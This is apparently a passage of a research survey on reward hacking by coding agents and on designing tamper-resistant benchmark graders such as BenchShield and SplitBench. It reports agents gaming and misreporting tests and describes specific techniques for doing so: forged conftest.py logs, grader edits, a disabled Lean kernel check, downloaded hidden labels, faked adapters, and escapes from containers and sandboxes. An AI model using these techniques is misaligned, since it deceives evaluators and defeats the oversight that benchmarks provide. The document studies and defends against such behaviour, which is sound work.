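The label depends on the designer's goal as well as on the boundary. Armstrong (2019), in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, imagines an AI that earns reward when a human tester presses a button, and that tricks the tester into pressing it. This is wireheading if its builders wanted an honest test, but if the tester is a meddlesome government inspector whom they want to get rid of, the AI has done what they wanted, even though its software and behaviour are the same. The configuration file is a real example, because it is a cheat in a bug-fixing benchmark,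 but finding such files was the task of the auditing system that Wang and colleagues built.

Under all three descriptions, the patch scores 1 and the bug is still there. The descriptions differ in which part of the system a claim of "no incentive to tamper" covers, so anyone who makes that claim about a grader should say where the reward function begins.

The narrow description is usually the most useful for judging a real grader. It counts only the parts that run separately from the submission's code as protected, and treats everything else as an input that needs its own defence. This makes it clear when the protected part is just a short program that looks for the word PASSED. The exception is a change to the grader that outlasts the submission, as on AgentBench. The grader has then become a different function for the next task, and calling the change a false input would hide the damage.

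### A toy calculation

An example with invented numbers shows how these distinctions affect which action has the highest expected score. An agent chooses one of four actions on a programming task and receives a score of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, so its expected score is its chance of passing. It can do the work honestly, which passes 60% of the time, or hard-code guesses at the expected answers, which passes 20% of the time. It can also edit the grader or submit a file that forges the results, in either case without producing working code.

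The designer has three possible graders:

- In a *shared environment*, the tests run on the agent's own machine, in whatever state the agent left it.
- In a *fresh environment*, clean copies of the tests run in a new container together with the submission, as on SWE-bench.
- With *values compared outside*, the new container only runs the submission and sends back the values it returns. A program elsewhere compares them with the expected answers.

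| Action | Shared environment | Fresh environment | Values compared outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Edit the grader | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ship a file that forges results | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Hard-code guesses | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Shortcut past a weak test (added below) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

This paragraph leaves out the last row. In the shared environment, editing and forging tie at 1.00. Adding honest work to either gains nothing, so an agent with any reason to avoid work will skip it. In the fresh environment, editing is useless and the agent's best action is to forge, still at 1.00. Honest work scores highest, at 0.60, only when the comparison moves outside.

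The fresh environment removes the agent's incentive to edit the grader, but it doesn't penalize edits. An agent that works honestly and also edits its local copy of the tests still has an expected reward of 0.60. Agents may therefore keep making edits that achieve nothing, as did the five models that NIST caught changing test files.

If a current-reward-function agent in the shared environment scores each plan by running today's grader on the files it expects to submit, it faces the same payoffs as an ordinary agent in the fresh environment. Editing the grader earns 0.00, because the planned edit doesn't affect today's grader. Forging earns 1.00, because today's grader would load the forged file. In this example, isolation and current-reward-function optimization both remove the incentive to edit the grader, but neither removes the incentive to forge.

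Suppose one of the tests is weak, and a shortcut that doesn't do the task passes 90% of the time. In the first two environments, tampering is still the agent's best choice because it yields 1.00. When values are compared outside, the shortcut yields 0.90 and honest work yields 0.60. The weak test affects the agent's choice only once the designer has blocked tampering, so the designer may not discover it until after fixing the isolation.

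The scores are a poor guide to the effect of these changes. Without the weak test, moving the comparison outside lowers the average score from 1.00 to 0.60 but raises the share of tasks done from zero to 60%. With the weak test, the score falls only to 0.90, and the agent still does none of the tasks.

The numbers also show how strong each incentive is, which *Agent Incentives* acknowledges the diagrams alone cannot do. In the fresh environment, control over the grader would not raise an ordinary agent's score, because the agent already gets 1.00 by forging. With values compared outside and no weak test, control would raise its best score from 0.60 to 1.00, a gain of 0.40. With the weak test, the gain is 0.10. Closing the easier routes therefore increases what the agent would gain by breaching the isolation.

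Suppose the agent can attempt a breach that succeeds with probability p and otherwise leaves its honest work intact. Without the weak test, its expected score is 0.60 + 0.40p, which is higher than 0.60 for any p above zero. The designer has to keep p at zero or penalize failed attempts. A current-reward-function agent would gain nothing, at any value of p, from rewriting the comparison program.

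## Moving the grader out of reach, and how much that removes

In the toy calculation, the designer moved grading to a fresh environment in one step. In practice, engineers choose among several restrictions on a coding agent, and each blocks different ways the agent's actions can affect its score. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) compared six of these restrictions by working out which known exploits each would have prevented.

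### Six restrictions and their costs

The simplest restriction is to keep the grader's files off the agent's machine until the agent has stopped, as Rufus-Air does by uploading the tests at the end of an attempt. The agent then can't read the expected answers or edit the tests while it works. But the tests still run on a machine the agent could have altered. For example, the agent could replace a download utility with one that installs a tampered test runner. Hiding the tests also takes away one way for an honest agent to check its work.

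If the agent needs to see some of the files, the designer can mount them read-only in the agent's container so that the agent can't change them. The agent can still read everything in them, and it can alter the software around them, such as a library that the tests import. The protection also depends on the rest of the configuration. Inspect, the evaluation framework of Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), rejects a read-only mount from the host machine if the container's privileges could make it writable. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* explains that an agent could use a writable mount to rewrite a configuration file and give later runs more privileges than the designer intended.

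Running the agent as an unprivileged user lets the designer keep the tests, answers and reward file under a different account on the same machine. The agent then can't read or write those files if the designer has set their permissions correctly. Tasks that involve installing system software may need root, the administrator's account, so the designer has to adapt those tasks or give up this protection. UK AISI advises against relying on an unprivileged account to contain an adversarial model, because a capable model may get root in its container.

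Designers can also restrict system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel (the core of the operating system), such as requests to open a file or start a process. Containers on one machine usually share its kernel, so an agent that takes over the kernel also controls the graders in neighbouring containers. A filter can block dangerous calls, and giving each container its own kernel inside a small virtual machine is stronger protection.

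*Isolation Levels*, part of the documentation for METR's evaluation platform Hawk, describes the restrictions and slowdowns this can cause. Most tasks run unchanged at the strict setting, but none of Hawk's hardened environments can use a graphics processor, so a task that needs one has to run without the separate kernel. One kind of virtual machine records every program start before letting it proceed. In a loop that started one program after another, this cut the rate from about 410 starts a second to about 35.

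Blocking the network stops the agent from downloading published answers, or a newer version of the software in which the bug is already fixed. Tasks that install packages or use live websites then need a list of permitted hosts, and METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* warns that the agent may still be able to send data to a permitted host. The block also doesn't cover web searches that the model's provider runs on its own servers. A designer can easily lift the block by accident. Inspect's automatically generated container settings turn the network off, but custom settings replace them, and Docker, the underlying container software, allows outbound internet access by default.

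The most thorough of the six is a separate verifier, a grader that runs in a different environment from the agent and receives only a declared submission. Edited tests, replaced tools and programs still running in the background stay on the agent's machine. Harbor (2026), a framework for running agent tasks, added this option in May. It copies only the files the task's author listed, so the verifier can't examine a running process, and the agent must save everything the verifier needs in a listed file.

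A separate verifier can catch honest mistakes too. UK AISI's *PaperBench Scoring Design* concerns a benchmark in which an agent writes a script to reproduce the results of a research paper. The original scorer ran the script in the agent's sandbox (its isolated environment), where the script might work only because of a package or file the agent had left behind. The new design runs the script in a fresh sandbox, but leaves out files larger than 10 MB.

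### Where current frameworks put the grader

The important questions about a framework are where the submission's code runs and where the score is decided.

| Framework | Where the submission runs | Where the score is decided |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Usually the agent's sandbox | A scorer outside the sandbox |
| SWE-bench harness | A fresh container | A program outside it, which reads the test log |
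| METR's Task Standard | The agent's container | The same container, under a different user |
| Harbor, shared mode | The agent's container | The same container |
| Harbor, separate mode | A verifier container | The same verifier container |
| Harbor with Rewardkit Worker | A verifier container, under an unprivileged user | The same verifier container, under a different user |

Inspect shows why keeping the scoring program outside the agent's sandbox isn't enough. Its scorers run in the main evaluation process, except for commands they explicitly send to the sandbox, so the agent can't edit a scorer from inside its sandbox. But Houlamy and colleagues point out that a scorer that has to execute the agent's code typically sends it back to the sandbox where the agent worked. Its tests then run among whatever files and processes the agent left.

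The SWE-bench harness, which grades SWE-bench Verified, relies on the test log that the conftest.py file falsified. According to Houlamy and colleagues, the harness's developers acknowledge in a code comment that a patch can print lines that look like passing tests. The harness catches such lines only if the test command also exits with an error.

METR's Task Standard, an older format for evaluation tasks, relies on separate user accounts within one container. Hawk allows more separation. The program that runs the evaluation and calls the model stays outside the sandbox, and a task's author can put a scorer or hidden tests in another container with no network access. The evaluation program can still reach that container through a control channel that the network rules don't affect.

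In shared mode, Harbor copies the tests into the agent's container, runs them there and writes the score to a file. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, works this way. Harbor introduced separate mode as an option, but its *Environment variables* now labels that mode the default. Some tasks also use a database or other service in a container beside the agent's. Harbor's *Results and artifacts* explains that Harbor stops the agent's container in separate mode before collecting evidence from these services, so that programs left running in it can't interfere.

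Separate mode doesn't make the submission harmless. DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software projects, uses this mode but applies the agent's patch inside the verifier, so any file the patch adds is present when the tests run. To address this problem, Harbor proposed the Rewardkit Worker in October 2026, which lets a grader run submitted code as an unprivileged user so that the code no longer reports its own result. The expected answers remain in the same container, protected by file permissions. Each task's author must also decide whether to use the Worker and which of its outputs to trust. A grader that trusts the submitted program's exit code would still accept a false success.

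### The seven conditions in BenchShield

Comparing these arrangements requires a description of everything that can go wrong between the start of an attempt and its score. BenchShield, a checking tool built on such a description, divides an attempt into six phases:

```
setup → agent phase → handoff → outcome computation → reward collection → release
```

At handoff, the agent's submission goes to the grader. The tests or other checks run during outcome computation, and the benchmark reads the score during reward collection. At release, the benchmark provides logs, feedback or saved state, any of which may reach a later attempt.

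Zheng and colleagues traced published exploits through these phases to identify which boundary each had crossed. They arrived at seven conditions, which they call integrity dimensions. The last column gives an example of a violation on the median task.

| Dimension | Condition | Violation on the median task |
|---|---|---|
| I1, observation | Protected material stays hidden from the agent | The agent reads the expected answers |
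| I2, authority | The agent can't control anything that belongs to the grader | The agent edits the test file |
| I3, handoff | Only the declared submission reaches the grader | A conftest.py file arrives along with median.py |
| I4, reward provenance | The score comes from the grader's own output | The script reads a score that the agent wrote |
| I5, failure handling | Crashes, timeouts and skipped tests count as failures | The program ends before any test runs and scores 1 |
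| I6, release and reset | Logs and leftover files reveal nothing protected and don't affect later attempts | A log shows the next attempt the expected answers |
| I7, semantic adequacy | Passing means that the agent did the intended task | A lookup table passes all three tests |

A grader that violates I5 is *fail-open*, meaning it accepts work when grading has gone wrong. The dimensions only partly match the kinds of tampering. Editing the grader (I2) is typically reward-function tampering, while violations of I3, I4 and I5 often involve false inputs. Reading the answers (I1) changes neither the function nor its inputs, but it makes the specification gaming in the last row easier.

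Zheng and colleagues wrote a simplified model of the six phases in TLA+, a language for describing systems as states and the steps between them. A model checker called TLC then explored the states the model can reach. It checked that a safe configuration never violates I1 to I6, and that an honest agent can still finish, since a grader that accepted nothing would be safe but useless. The researchers also turned on each kind of vulnerability and had TLC search for a sequence of steps that led to a violation. The model records I7 for review but can't enforce it.

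Like a causal influence diagram, these checks establish facts only about the model. Someone still has to show that the permissions, network rules and file transfers on a real machine match it. The model also treats a declared submission as a single object, so it cannot represent harmful code inside a permitted file.

BenchShield uses the model in two ways. Before an attempt, it examines a task's files for paths through which the agent's influence, protected information, a failure or leftover state could affect the score. During the attempt, it records events at the boundaries to determine whether the agent used such a path. These records are needed because the same vulnerable task can have both honest and dishonest runs.

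On three benchmarks, the examination of task files found 77 to 100% of the complete exploit chains that human annotators had identified. BenchJack, the auditing system from Wang and colleagues, found 23 to 94% when Zheng and colleagues ran it without its exploit-generation step. In the test of run-time evidence, BenchShield reached a verdict on 126 of 144 cases and was right in 96% of those. It never certified an exploit run as valid. However, in two exploit runs it found that the task was vulnerable but found no evidence that the agent had used the weakness, and in three honest runs it wrongly flagged the agent for cheating.

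A language model given only the task, the agent's actions and the outcome was right 36% of the time. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent's record alone contains too little information. The model was wrong about equally often on honest and dishonest runs, so guessing would have done better. This suggests that it may also have applied a different standard from the annotators for what counts as reward hacking.

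### What agents did in 456 runs

Zheng and colleagues collected real exploits from more than 31,000 public runs on Terminal-Bench 3, SkillsBench and ClawsBench. Three annotators independently reviewed 456 of the runs, and 314 (69%) received a final label of reward hacking. That percentage doesn't estimate how often agents cheat, because the runs were selected for having complete records and some contain exploits that researchers had deliberately elicited.

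The 314 runs contain 419 separate exploit episodes. On Terminal-Bench 3, agents mostly took shortcuts past inadequate checks (I7) or gained control of something that belonged to the grader (I2). On ClawsBench, which uses simulated office services, nearly all the episodes involved reading protected information (I1).

Agents usually did legitimate work before trying an exploit. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success came at 76%. Inspecting only the starting state and the final answer would miss what happened in between.

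Many exploits combined several faults. In 110 episodes, the first fault differed from the one that produced the outcome, and the first was often control over the grader's state. That control led to a score from an untrusted source in 24 cases and to fail-open grading in 21.

### How much each restriction removes

For each of the 419 episodes, Zheng and colleagues asked whether a given restriction alone would have made the route impossible. The episodes came from 178 task packages, each containing a task's instructions, files and tests. They counted a package as removed on a dimension only if the restriction blocked every episode recorded for that package.

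| Restriction used alone | Share of exposed packages removed |
|---|---|
| Hide grader files until grading | Most of the separate verifier's effect on I1 |
| Mount task files read-only | A third on I2 |
| Run the agent as an unprivileged user | About half on I1 and I2 |
| Restrict system calls and privileges | 2% |
| Block the network | 2% |
| Run a separate verifier | 82 to 95% on each of I1 to I4 |

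The success of hiding files shows that most leaks were answers left on the agent's machine. Making files read-only did less because agents could still tamper with the software around them, write through a running service or put the exploit in the submission itself. Blocking the network had little effect because the exploits in this corpus were mostly local, so the result doesn't show that network access is harmless on a benchmark whose answers are online.

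Of the six, only a separate verifier removed any exposure on I3, I4 or I6. In the formal model, it blocks I1, I3 and I4 completely. The measured figures are lower partly because real tasks contain routes that the model leaves out, such as answers in a mailbox the agent must read, or harmful content inside the one file it must submit.

None of the six removed any exposure on I5 or I7. Both depend on how the grader interprets a result, and moving the grader to another machine doesn't correct an unsound interpretation. For example, UK AISI warns that when a command's output exceeds 10 MB, Inspect's built-in sandboxes discard the beginning and still report success. A scorer that reads this output could then base its verdict on an incomplete record, even if it runs on a perfectly isolated machine.

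A separate verifier could still prevent the fail-open episodes in which the agent first had to take control of the grader's files, because isolation could block that step. But isolation wouldn't stop a submission that can trigger the fault directly, like the version of median.py that ends the program early.

The percentages describe known routes to cheating, and Zheng and colleagues did not rerun agents under each restriction. An agent that finds one route closed may look for another. In the toy calculation, for example, moving to a fresh environment made forging results the best choice. The actual fall in cheating could therefore be smaller than 82 to 95%.

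### Two payouts from isolated verifiers

Two runs on Terminal-Bench 3 received full reward from separate verifiers that the agents had not altered.

The first task was to prove a theorem in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel performs the decisive check. In its proof file, the agent turned on a debugging option that skips this check, then supplied an invalid proof. The verifier applied the agent's permitted changes, rebuilt the project from scratch in a clean environment and awarded a score of 1.00. The rebuild didn't catch this because the instruction to skip the check was part of the submission.

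This is reward-input tampering if the reward function is described narrowly, as only the parts that run apart from the submission. The grader treats a successful build as evidence that the kernel has accepted the proof, and the submission made the build succeed without that acceptance. If the reward function also includes the kernel, this is reward-function tampering, because the submission switched off part of the mechanism. The narrow description fits better here because the next submission gets a working kernel again.

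Rejecting files that contain this option would fix only one symptom. Zheng and colleagues trace the fault to the handoff, which lets the agent's files configure the program that grades them. A sounder grader would take its settings from somewhere the submission can't affect.

The second task was to work out which telecom billing records belong to the same customer (entity resolution). The agent found the task's public source repository, downloaded the hidden labels and converted them into the required file. Ten tests passed and the run scored 1.00. Another agent built a working method from the supplied records and received the same reward.

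By the definitions used here, this is specification gaming rather than either kind of tampering. The submitted groups were correct, and the grader compared them accurately with the right answers. But the grader rewards a correct file however the agent obtained it, and the designer wanted the agent to infer the groups from the records. A network block would have prevented this download, though it can't help if a model has already learned the published answers in training.

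Current-reward-function optimization wouldn't prevent either exploit, since today's grader already awards 1.00 for both.

In a third case in the corpus, the submission tampered with the grader after the agent had stopped. The task was to write a program that plans movements for a walking robot, which the grader then checks in a physics simulation. When the grader ran the program, the program rewrote the grader's file describing the robot, making the body almost weightless so that nearly any movement would pass. The record of the agent's actions contains no write to that file, because the change happened inside the grader's process. SplitBench, the framework from Houlamy and colleagues, addresses this problem by judging results outside the environment that runs the submission.

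### Getting past the isolation itself

The designer of a task may not control every layer that protects it. In a SkillsBench task based on the game Civilization VI, the agent ran as an unprivileged user and couldn't write to the directory the grader would read. It found that the service managing its container accepted commands from inside the container without a password, and used that service to put its answer in the protected directory. A later validity check rejected the file, so the run scored zero.

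The service belonged to the sandbox provider and appeared in none of the task's files, so the author could not have found the weakness by reviewing the task. Zheng and colleagues point out that every benchmark using the same sandbox configuration has this weakness.

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's evaluations got outside their intended environment, and five of them changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026). Whether a grader is out of reach thus depends on the agent's capabilities, so a boundary that held for one model needs retesting with a stronger one.

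## Judging results outside the place where the agent's code runs

A separate verifier still runs the submission, usually in the same process as the tests, so the tricks that worked on the median task work just as well on a clean machine. These include ending the program early and returning an object that compares as equal to anything.

### Why a shared process is no boundary

Programming contests faced this problem before coding agents did. Since 2010, contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics have written functions that a small checking program calls, and the contest system links the two into one program. *Security of Grading Systems* (Mareš, 2021) gives the example of a game in which the contestant's code must find a secret number by asking at most 20 questions. The checking program counts the questions, but the contestant's code can get around the limit without finding the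 counter. It can clone the running process, ask its questions in the clone, pass the answers back to the original and discard the clone, so the count in the original never increases.

Organisers tried to make such attacks harder by giving the checking program's functions names that were hard to guess and having it write a secret string at the start of its output to expose forgeries. But contestants could define their own version of the standard output function, which the checking program would then call, passing it the secret string along with the result. Mareš considers patching such holes futile, because nothing can reliably separate two pieces of machine code inside one process. For tasks that read an input and produce an output, the paper recommends checking the output outside the sandbox after the submission has stopped.

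Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, show how inaccurate verdicts can become when the grader and the submission share a process. They trained four open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) on programming problems, with pytest's verdict as part of the reward. They audited the submissions with a second grader that doesn't run pytest. It loads the submission in an isolated subprocess, calls the function directly and compares each returned value, as text, with the expected one. A submission that exits early returns no value and fails. An object written to equal anything it is compared with also fails, because comparing text doesn't use the object's own equality method. A conftest.py file has no effect because only pytest loads it.

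In one setting, the models' instructions described all three tricks. The share of submissions that passed pytest rose during training, while the share that passed the second grader stayed near zero. Instructions that prohibited the tricks delayed and reduced their use but didn't prevent it.

### How SplitBench grades one expression

SplitBench applies the same remedy to whole benchmarks. In what Houlamy and colleagues call *split verification*, one environment runs the tests and a trusted program elsewhere judges the results. A coding agent leaves behind a modified environment rather than a single program like a contest submission, so SplitBench must first determine which changes belong to the submission. It assumes that the submission's code will take over any machine that runs it, and that the agent may know everything about the grading except the hidden test data and a random seed that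 the operator chooses for each run.

In one DeepSWE task, the agent must add Python-style slice steps to ABS, a small scripting language with an interpreter written in Go. For example, "abcdef"[::2] should return every second character, "ace". In the original grader, a single Go test contains the expression, the expected answer and the comparison, and it runs together with the interpreter that the agent modified.

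After the agent stops, SplitBench's capture program compares the files in the task's declared directories with the originals and lists each changed file. For ABS, it covers the interpreter's repository except the Go test files and the build cache, so edited tests and precompiled programs are not captured. A replaced download utility is not captured either, because it lies outside the declared directories. The capture program has no network access and executes nothing from the agent's workspace. SplitBench checks the program's output, so an agent that took control of the program could add only files that the agent could have written anyway.

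During replay, SplitBench copies the changed files onto a fresh copy of the task's original image. It builds the modified interpreter once, before any test input arrives, and saves the result as a snapshot. Each test, or group of tests that the original benchmark ran together, starts from its own copy of the snapshot, so it cannot affect the others. In one Terminal-Bench task, the original grader ran the Python side of a program and then its compiled C side in the same environment, so the Python side could replace the C program with one that printed the expected answer.

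*Challenge.* The trusted program, called the Oracle, keeps each expected answer and sends only the input:

```
kept by the Oracle:        "abcdef"[::2]    expected: "ace"
sent as the challenge:     "abcdef"[::2]
reported by the adapter:   type: string     value: "ace"
```

The agent has already stopped, so it never sees the challenge. Its code receives the challenge but has no network connection through which to pass it on.

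A small program called the adapter runs the interpreter on each expression and reports the type and value of the result, or the error message. It contains no expected answers and doesn't check whether a value is correct.

SplitBench accepts the report only if it is a single piece of structured data that fits a declared format and size. A crash, a timeout or a malformed report fails the test. The Oracle then compares the reported values with the expected ones, and the submission passes only if every test passes. The converted ABS task has 109 inputs from 12 original tests. Its adapter has about 300 lines of code and its Oracle has 259.

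Some tasks can be graded without running the agent's code. For example, when a task asks for the winning moves in a chess position, the Oracle reads the agent's answer file and compares the moves with the correct ones.

On the median task, the Oracle would send the list [3, 1, 2] and check that the reported answer is 2. A submission that exits early would fail because it would produce no valid report. An object that compares equal to everything would have to be reported as a specific value, and would pass only if that value were 2. A conftest.py file could at most take over the adapter and write an arbitrary report, which would help only if the agent's code could supply the right numbers. The lookup table would still pass if the agent knew the lists and answers in advance.

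### Converting 180 existing tasks

Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert all 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1 and succeeded with 180. A conversion keeps the instructions, tests and assertions and changes only how the grading runs. One AI agent wrote each conversion and revised it until a reviewer agent, which looked for ways to break it, approved. At public prices, the median cost was about $10 per task. The reviewer found problems in 173 of the 180 conversions, including security problems in 67, so an unreviewed conversion would often have been unsafe.

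Before admitting a conversion, the researchers ran trial submissions through both SplitBench and the benchmark's original grader. The official solution had to pass both graders, an unchanged project had to fail both, and plausible wrong solutions had to receive the same verdict from both. The submissions also included task-specific attacks on the grading. Of the 429 attacks, the original graders accepted 230 and SplitBench accepted none.

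The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers included a conversion only if it rejected every attack tailored to its task. They did not apply this rule to the original graders, so the 230 is real evidence of how easily an attack written for a particular task can fool them.

The researchers also checked whether both graders give ordinary work the same verdict. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol attempted every task twice under each grader, and the other grader then scored a copy of the files from each attempt. The graders agreed on 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7%.

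Of the 18 disagreements, 12 arose because the agent had changed the tests to fit its own code or added tests that didn't compile. The original grader ran the agent's versions, while SplitBench ran the benchmark's. In five more, the tests had crashed and the original grader counted them as passed. The last involved a program whose result depended on timing.

The 98.7% agreement excludes seven attempts that received no verdict to compare, because an error shared by two conversions made SplitBench reject files containing symbolic links. It also excludes five tasks whose original tests check something that a copy of the files doesn't include, such as a running server. Since the agents in this study were trying to do the tasks, the agreement is little evidence of how either grader would treat a forged result.

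### What an informed attacker still gets past

In a harder test, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to obtain a passing verdict on each converted task without solving it. It made one attempt per task at each of two levels of knowledge. At the limited level, it had the task and a description of SplitBench's design. At the full level, it also had the code of the adapter and the Oracle, but not the hidden data. The model's own safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts, usually before it had built anything.

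| | Limited knowledge | Grading code in view |
|---|---|---|
| Completed attempts | 139 | 168 |
| Passed without solving the task | 22 | 42 |
| – through weak tests | 14 | 33 |
| – through public answers | 7 | 5 |
| – through a faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| – through a conversion error | 1 | 1 |
| – through a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |

The attacker thus passed 16% of completed attempts with limited knowledge and 25% when it could see the grading code. Seeing the code probably helped, since 20 of the 34 tasks with exploitable tests were exploited only when the attacker could see it. But the safeguards stopped 41 attempts with limited knowledge and only 12 with the code visible, so the two rates cover somewhat different sets of tasks.

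Weak tests account for 47 of the 64 passes. In one task, the agent must count the tokens (units of text) in a dataset and write the number to a file. The test only checks that the right number appears somewhere in the file, so the attacker wrote out every number below ten million. Another task scores an image by its similarity to the correct one, and a one-pixel image passed. SplitBench has these faults because it keeps the original tests when it converts a task. The original graders accepted 40 of the 47 submissions and rejected the other seven for reasons unrelated to the attack.

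Twelve passes relied only on published answers, which the attacker remembered from training or found online. Another two came from mistakes in the conversions. One conversion did not grade the server the agent was supposed to set up, and the other had a comment in the Oracle's code that stated the right chess move.

Houlamy and colleagues told the attacker not to try to escape its container or attack the network components, because the attacker's own safeguards otherwise stopped it. They reviewed those parts of the code separately. The attacker never passed by exploiting a flaw in SplitBench. Given the restrictions, that result is evidence about how SplitBench handles submissions and reports, but it provides little evidence about whether an attacker could escape the containers.

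The attacker also ran against the original graders. The safeguards intervened in 264 of 360 attempts, so the results can't be used to estimate a general success rate. Of the 96 attempts that finished, 71 passed without solving the task. When SplitBench graded the same files, it rejected 55 of them. The other 16 still passed because the tests were weak or the answers were public.

### The comparison as reward function, the container as sensor

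In Everitt and colleagues' model of input tampering, the ABS task's observation is the adapter's report, the relevant feature is the modified interpreter's behavior, and Θ^O is the relationship between the two. The agent's code runs beside the adapter, so the agent can make the adapter report anything. SplitBench assumes this and treats the whole execution environment as an untrusted sensor.

The reward function is then the comparison on the trusted side. Let v_i be the value reported for input i and v*_i the expected one:

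```
score = 1   if v_i = v*_i for every input i
score = 0   otherwise
```

On SWE-bench Verified, the trusted program only read pytest's log. SplitBench moves the assertions to the trusted side, so protected code does most of the judging. The trusted-side comparison also fits the theorists' description of a reward function better than pytest does. It takes concrete data as input and returns the same verdict each time, and the operator can rerun it on any stored report.

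As long as the isolation holds, the submission cannot change the comparison, so even an ordinary reward maximiser has no reason to try to rewrite it. The submission is meant to affect the comparison only through the report, but even a report can do damage. In one conversion, the Oracle reserved memory based on a number in the report, so a very large number could have exhausted the machine's memory. The reviewer found the fault, and SplitBench now limits the memory of every Oracle.

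The agent may still have an incentive to falsify the report. Let q be the chance that it can supply all the right values without doing the task, and h the chance that honest work passes. Forging has an expected score of q, so it beats honest work when q is greater than h. On SWE-bench Verified, q was 1, because a forger only had to write PASSED beside each test. On SplitBench, q depends on the task. A program that returns the right string for dozens of unfamiliar slice expressions has more or less implemented slicing, but a forger can easily supply the right answers when every one of them is "an error".

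The causal influence diagram still contains a path from the agent's action through Θ^O and the report to the reward, so it can't prove that the agent has no incentive to tamper with the report. The earlier toy calculation in effect assumed that q is zero, which is why forgery scored 0.00 when values are compared outside. If the forger can guess the answers as well as the agent that hard-codes them, forgery would earn 0.20. Unpublished tests lower q, and so would answers that the grader can check with a certificate or a statistical test.

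### Are the faked implementations tampering or gaming?

Three attempts passed without the feature the task asked for, because the submission's code interfered with the adapter and produced the right values. In all three, the agent could see the grading code.

- One task was to add rolling-window statistics, such as averages over the last few rows, to a data library called narwhals. The submission passed the tests' calls to pandas, another library that already computes these statistics.
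- A second task was to make a library reject header values that contain line breaks. The submission left the library as it was and replaced a function in the adapter. The new function looked for a line break in the input and reported a rejection.
- A third task was to add a feature to a Go networking library. The submission stopped the tests from running and wrote the report itself. The expected outcomes, such as an error or a blocked call, followed from the task and the Oracle's code.

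Houlamy and colleagues treat these passes as the result of a gap between what the tests check and what the task intends. They group the passes with submissions that meet the acceptance conditions by an unintended route, which would make them specification gaming. The reported values were correct and the comparison judged them accurately, which supports this view. The researchers also conclude that only stricter acceptance conditions could reject such submissions, as is the case when tests are weak.

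The definition from Everitt and colleagues supports the opposite conclusion. They characterise the relationship between a feature and the observation, somewhat loosely, by how the observation would respond if someone changed the feature beforehand. If someone had secretly repaired the header library before grading, or broken it further, the report would have been the same, because the replaced function never used the library. Likewise, the Go submission would have written its report whatever the state of the networking library, and pandas would have produced the test results whatever narwhals contained. The reports no longer depended on the features they were supposed to measure, so all three cases are reward-input tampering.

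The file containing every number below ten million, by contrast, is specification gaming without input tampering. The Oracle received an accurate copy of the file, and a different file would have produced a different observation. The fault was in the rule that accepted the file. The narwhals submission would also have been gaming of this kind, or perhaps an acceptable solution, if it had made the library itself call pandas for every user.

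The forgery in the header case looked for a line break, much as the requested repair would, but it did so in the adapter, where it protected no user of the library. Comparing values can't reveal which program computed them. The original grader rejected all three submissions, but only because their code targeted SplitBench's adapter and did nothing in the original test program.

A reviewer could find this kind of cheat by reading the submission. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training system that grades patches in a separate environment, then has a model examine the code of those that pass and gives no reward to any it classifies as successful hacks. Houlamy and colleagues prefer to leave the decision to a person, since an agent writes its own transcript and could use it to mislead an automated reviewer.

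### What the split can't grade, and what it takes on trust

SplitBench can judge only a submission's outputs. It excluded 14 Terminal-Bench tasks by design, including some that require a running service or special system privileges. Four set a speed target, which SplitBench can't check because the agent's code controls the environment where the timing would happen. Another eight tasks failed to convert for other reasons, such as their size or an official solution that failed the benchmark's own tests.

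In 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions, SplitBench still accepts some test results without checking them. These results come from regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken existing behaviour. A task can have thousands of these tests, and converting each one would have taken a lot of work, so the Oracle relies on the test runner's report that they passed. A submission can forge that report. Forging it isn't enough to pass the task, because the Oracle still checks the values for the new feature. But an agent could build the feature, break something else in the project and hide the damage by forging the regression results.

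All of SplitBench's boundaries also depend on the security of its Docker container. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, according to Houlamy and colleagues, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and take full control of the host machine. The same exploit would defeat every boundary in SplitBench and expose the expected answers. The design would also work with small virtual machines, which provide stronger isolation, but that alone wouldn't have stopped the conftest.py hook, which used only the access the benchmark gave it.

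### Three graders that draw the line elsewhere

Other recent benchmarks run the agent's code and reach the verdict in different places:

| Benchmark | Where the agent's code runs | Where the verdict comes from |
|---|---|---|
| SplitBench | A fresh environment for each test or group | A trusted program outside it |
| MirrorCode | Containers for the agent's code | Outside those containers |
| *Multi-step SWE* | A verifier container, under an unprivileged user | The same container, under a different user |
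| sudo L7 | The agent's own container | A model working in that container |

In MirrorCode, agents have to rebuild a program from its behaviour. Houlamy and colleagues note that MirrorCode too compares outputs outside the containers that run the agent's code. It covers only tasks in which the new program's output must match a reference program's.

*Multi-step SWE* keeps the expected outputs in the same container as the agent's code and relies on user accounts to stop the code from reading them. Its designers attacked early versions of their graders. In one attack, a C program passed 62 of 133 tests by opening the files of expected outputs. In another, a background process rewrote the reward file. The user accounts now block the first attack, and the score passes through a channel that the code can't write to. These protections depend on the operating system enforcing its permissions, whereas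 SplitBench keeps the answers out of the container.

In return, *Multi-step SWE* can grade speed. The verifier builds the timing program itself and confirms that it is timing the function the library actually uses. During development, one submission stored its answers and returned them when inputs were repeated, which made an encryption function appear 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the official solution. The verifier now changes the inputs on every timed call. To catch borrowed implementations like the one in the narwhals case, it also scans the agent's files for foreign programs and monitors whether graded programs hand their work to another process.

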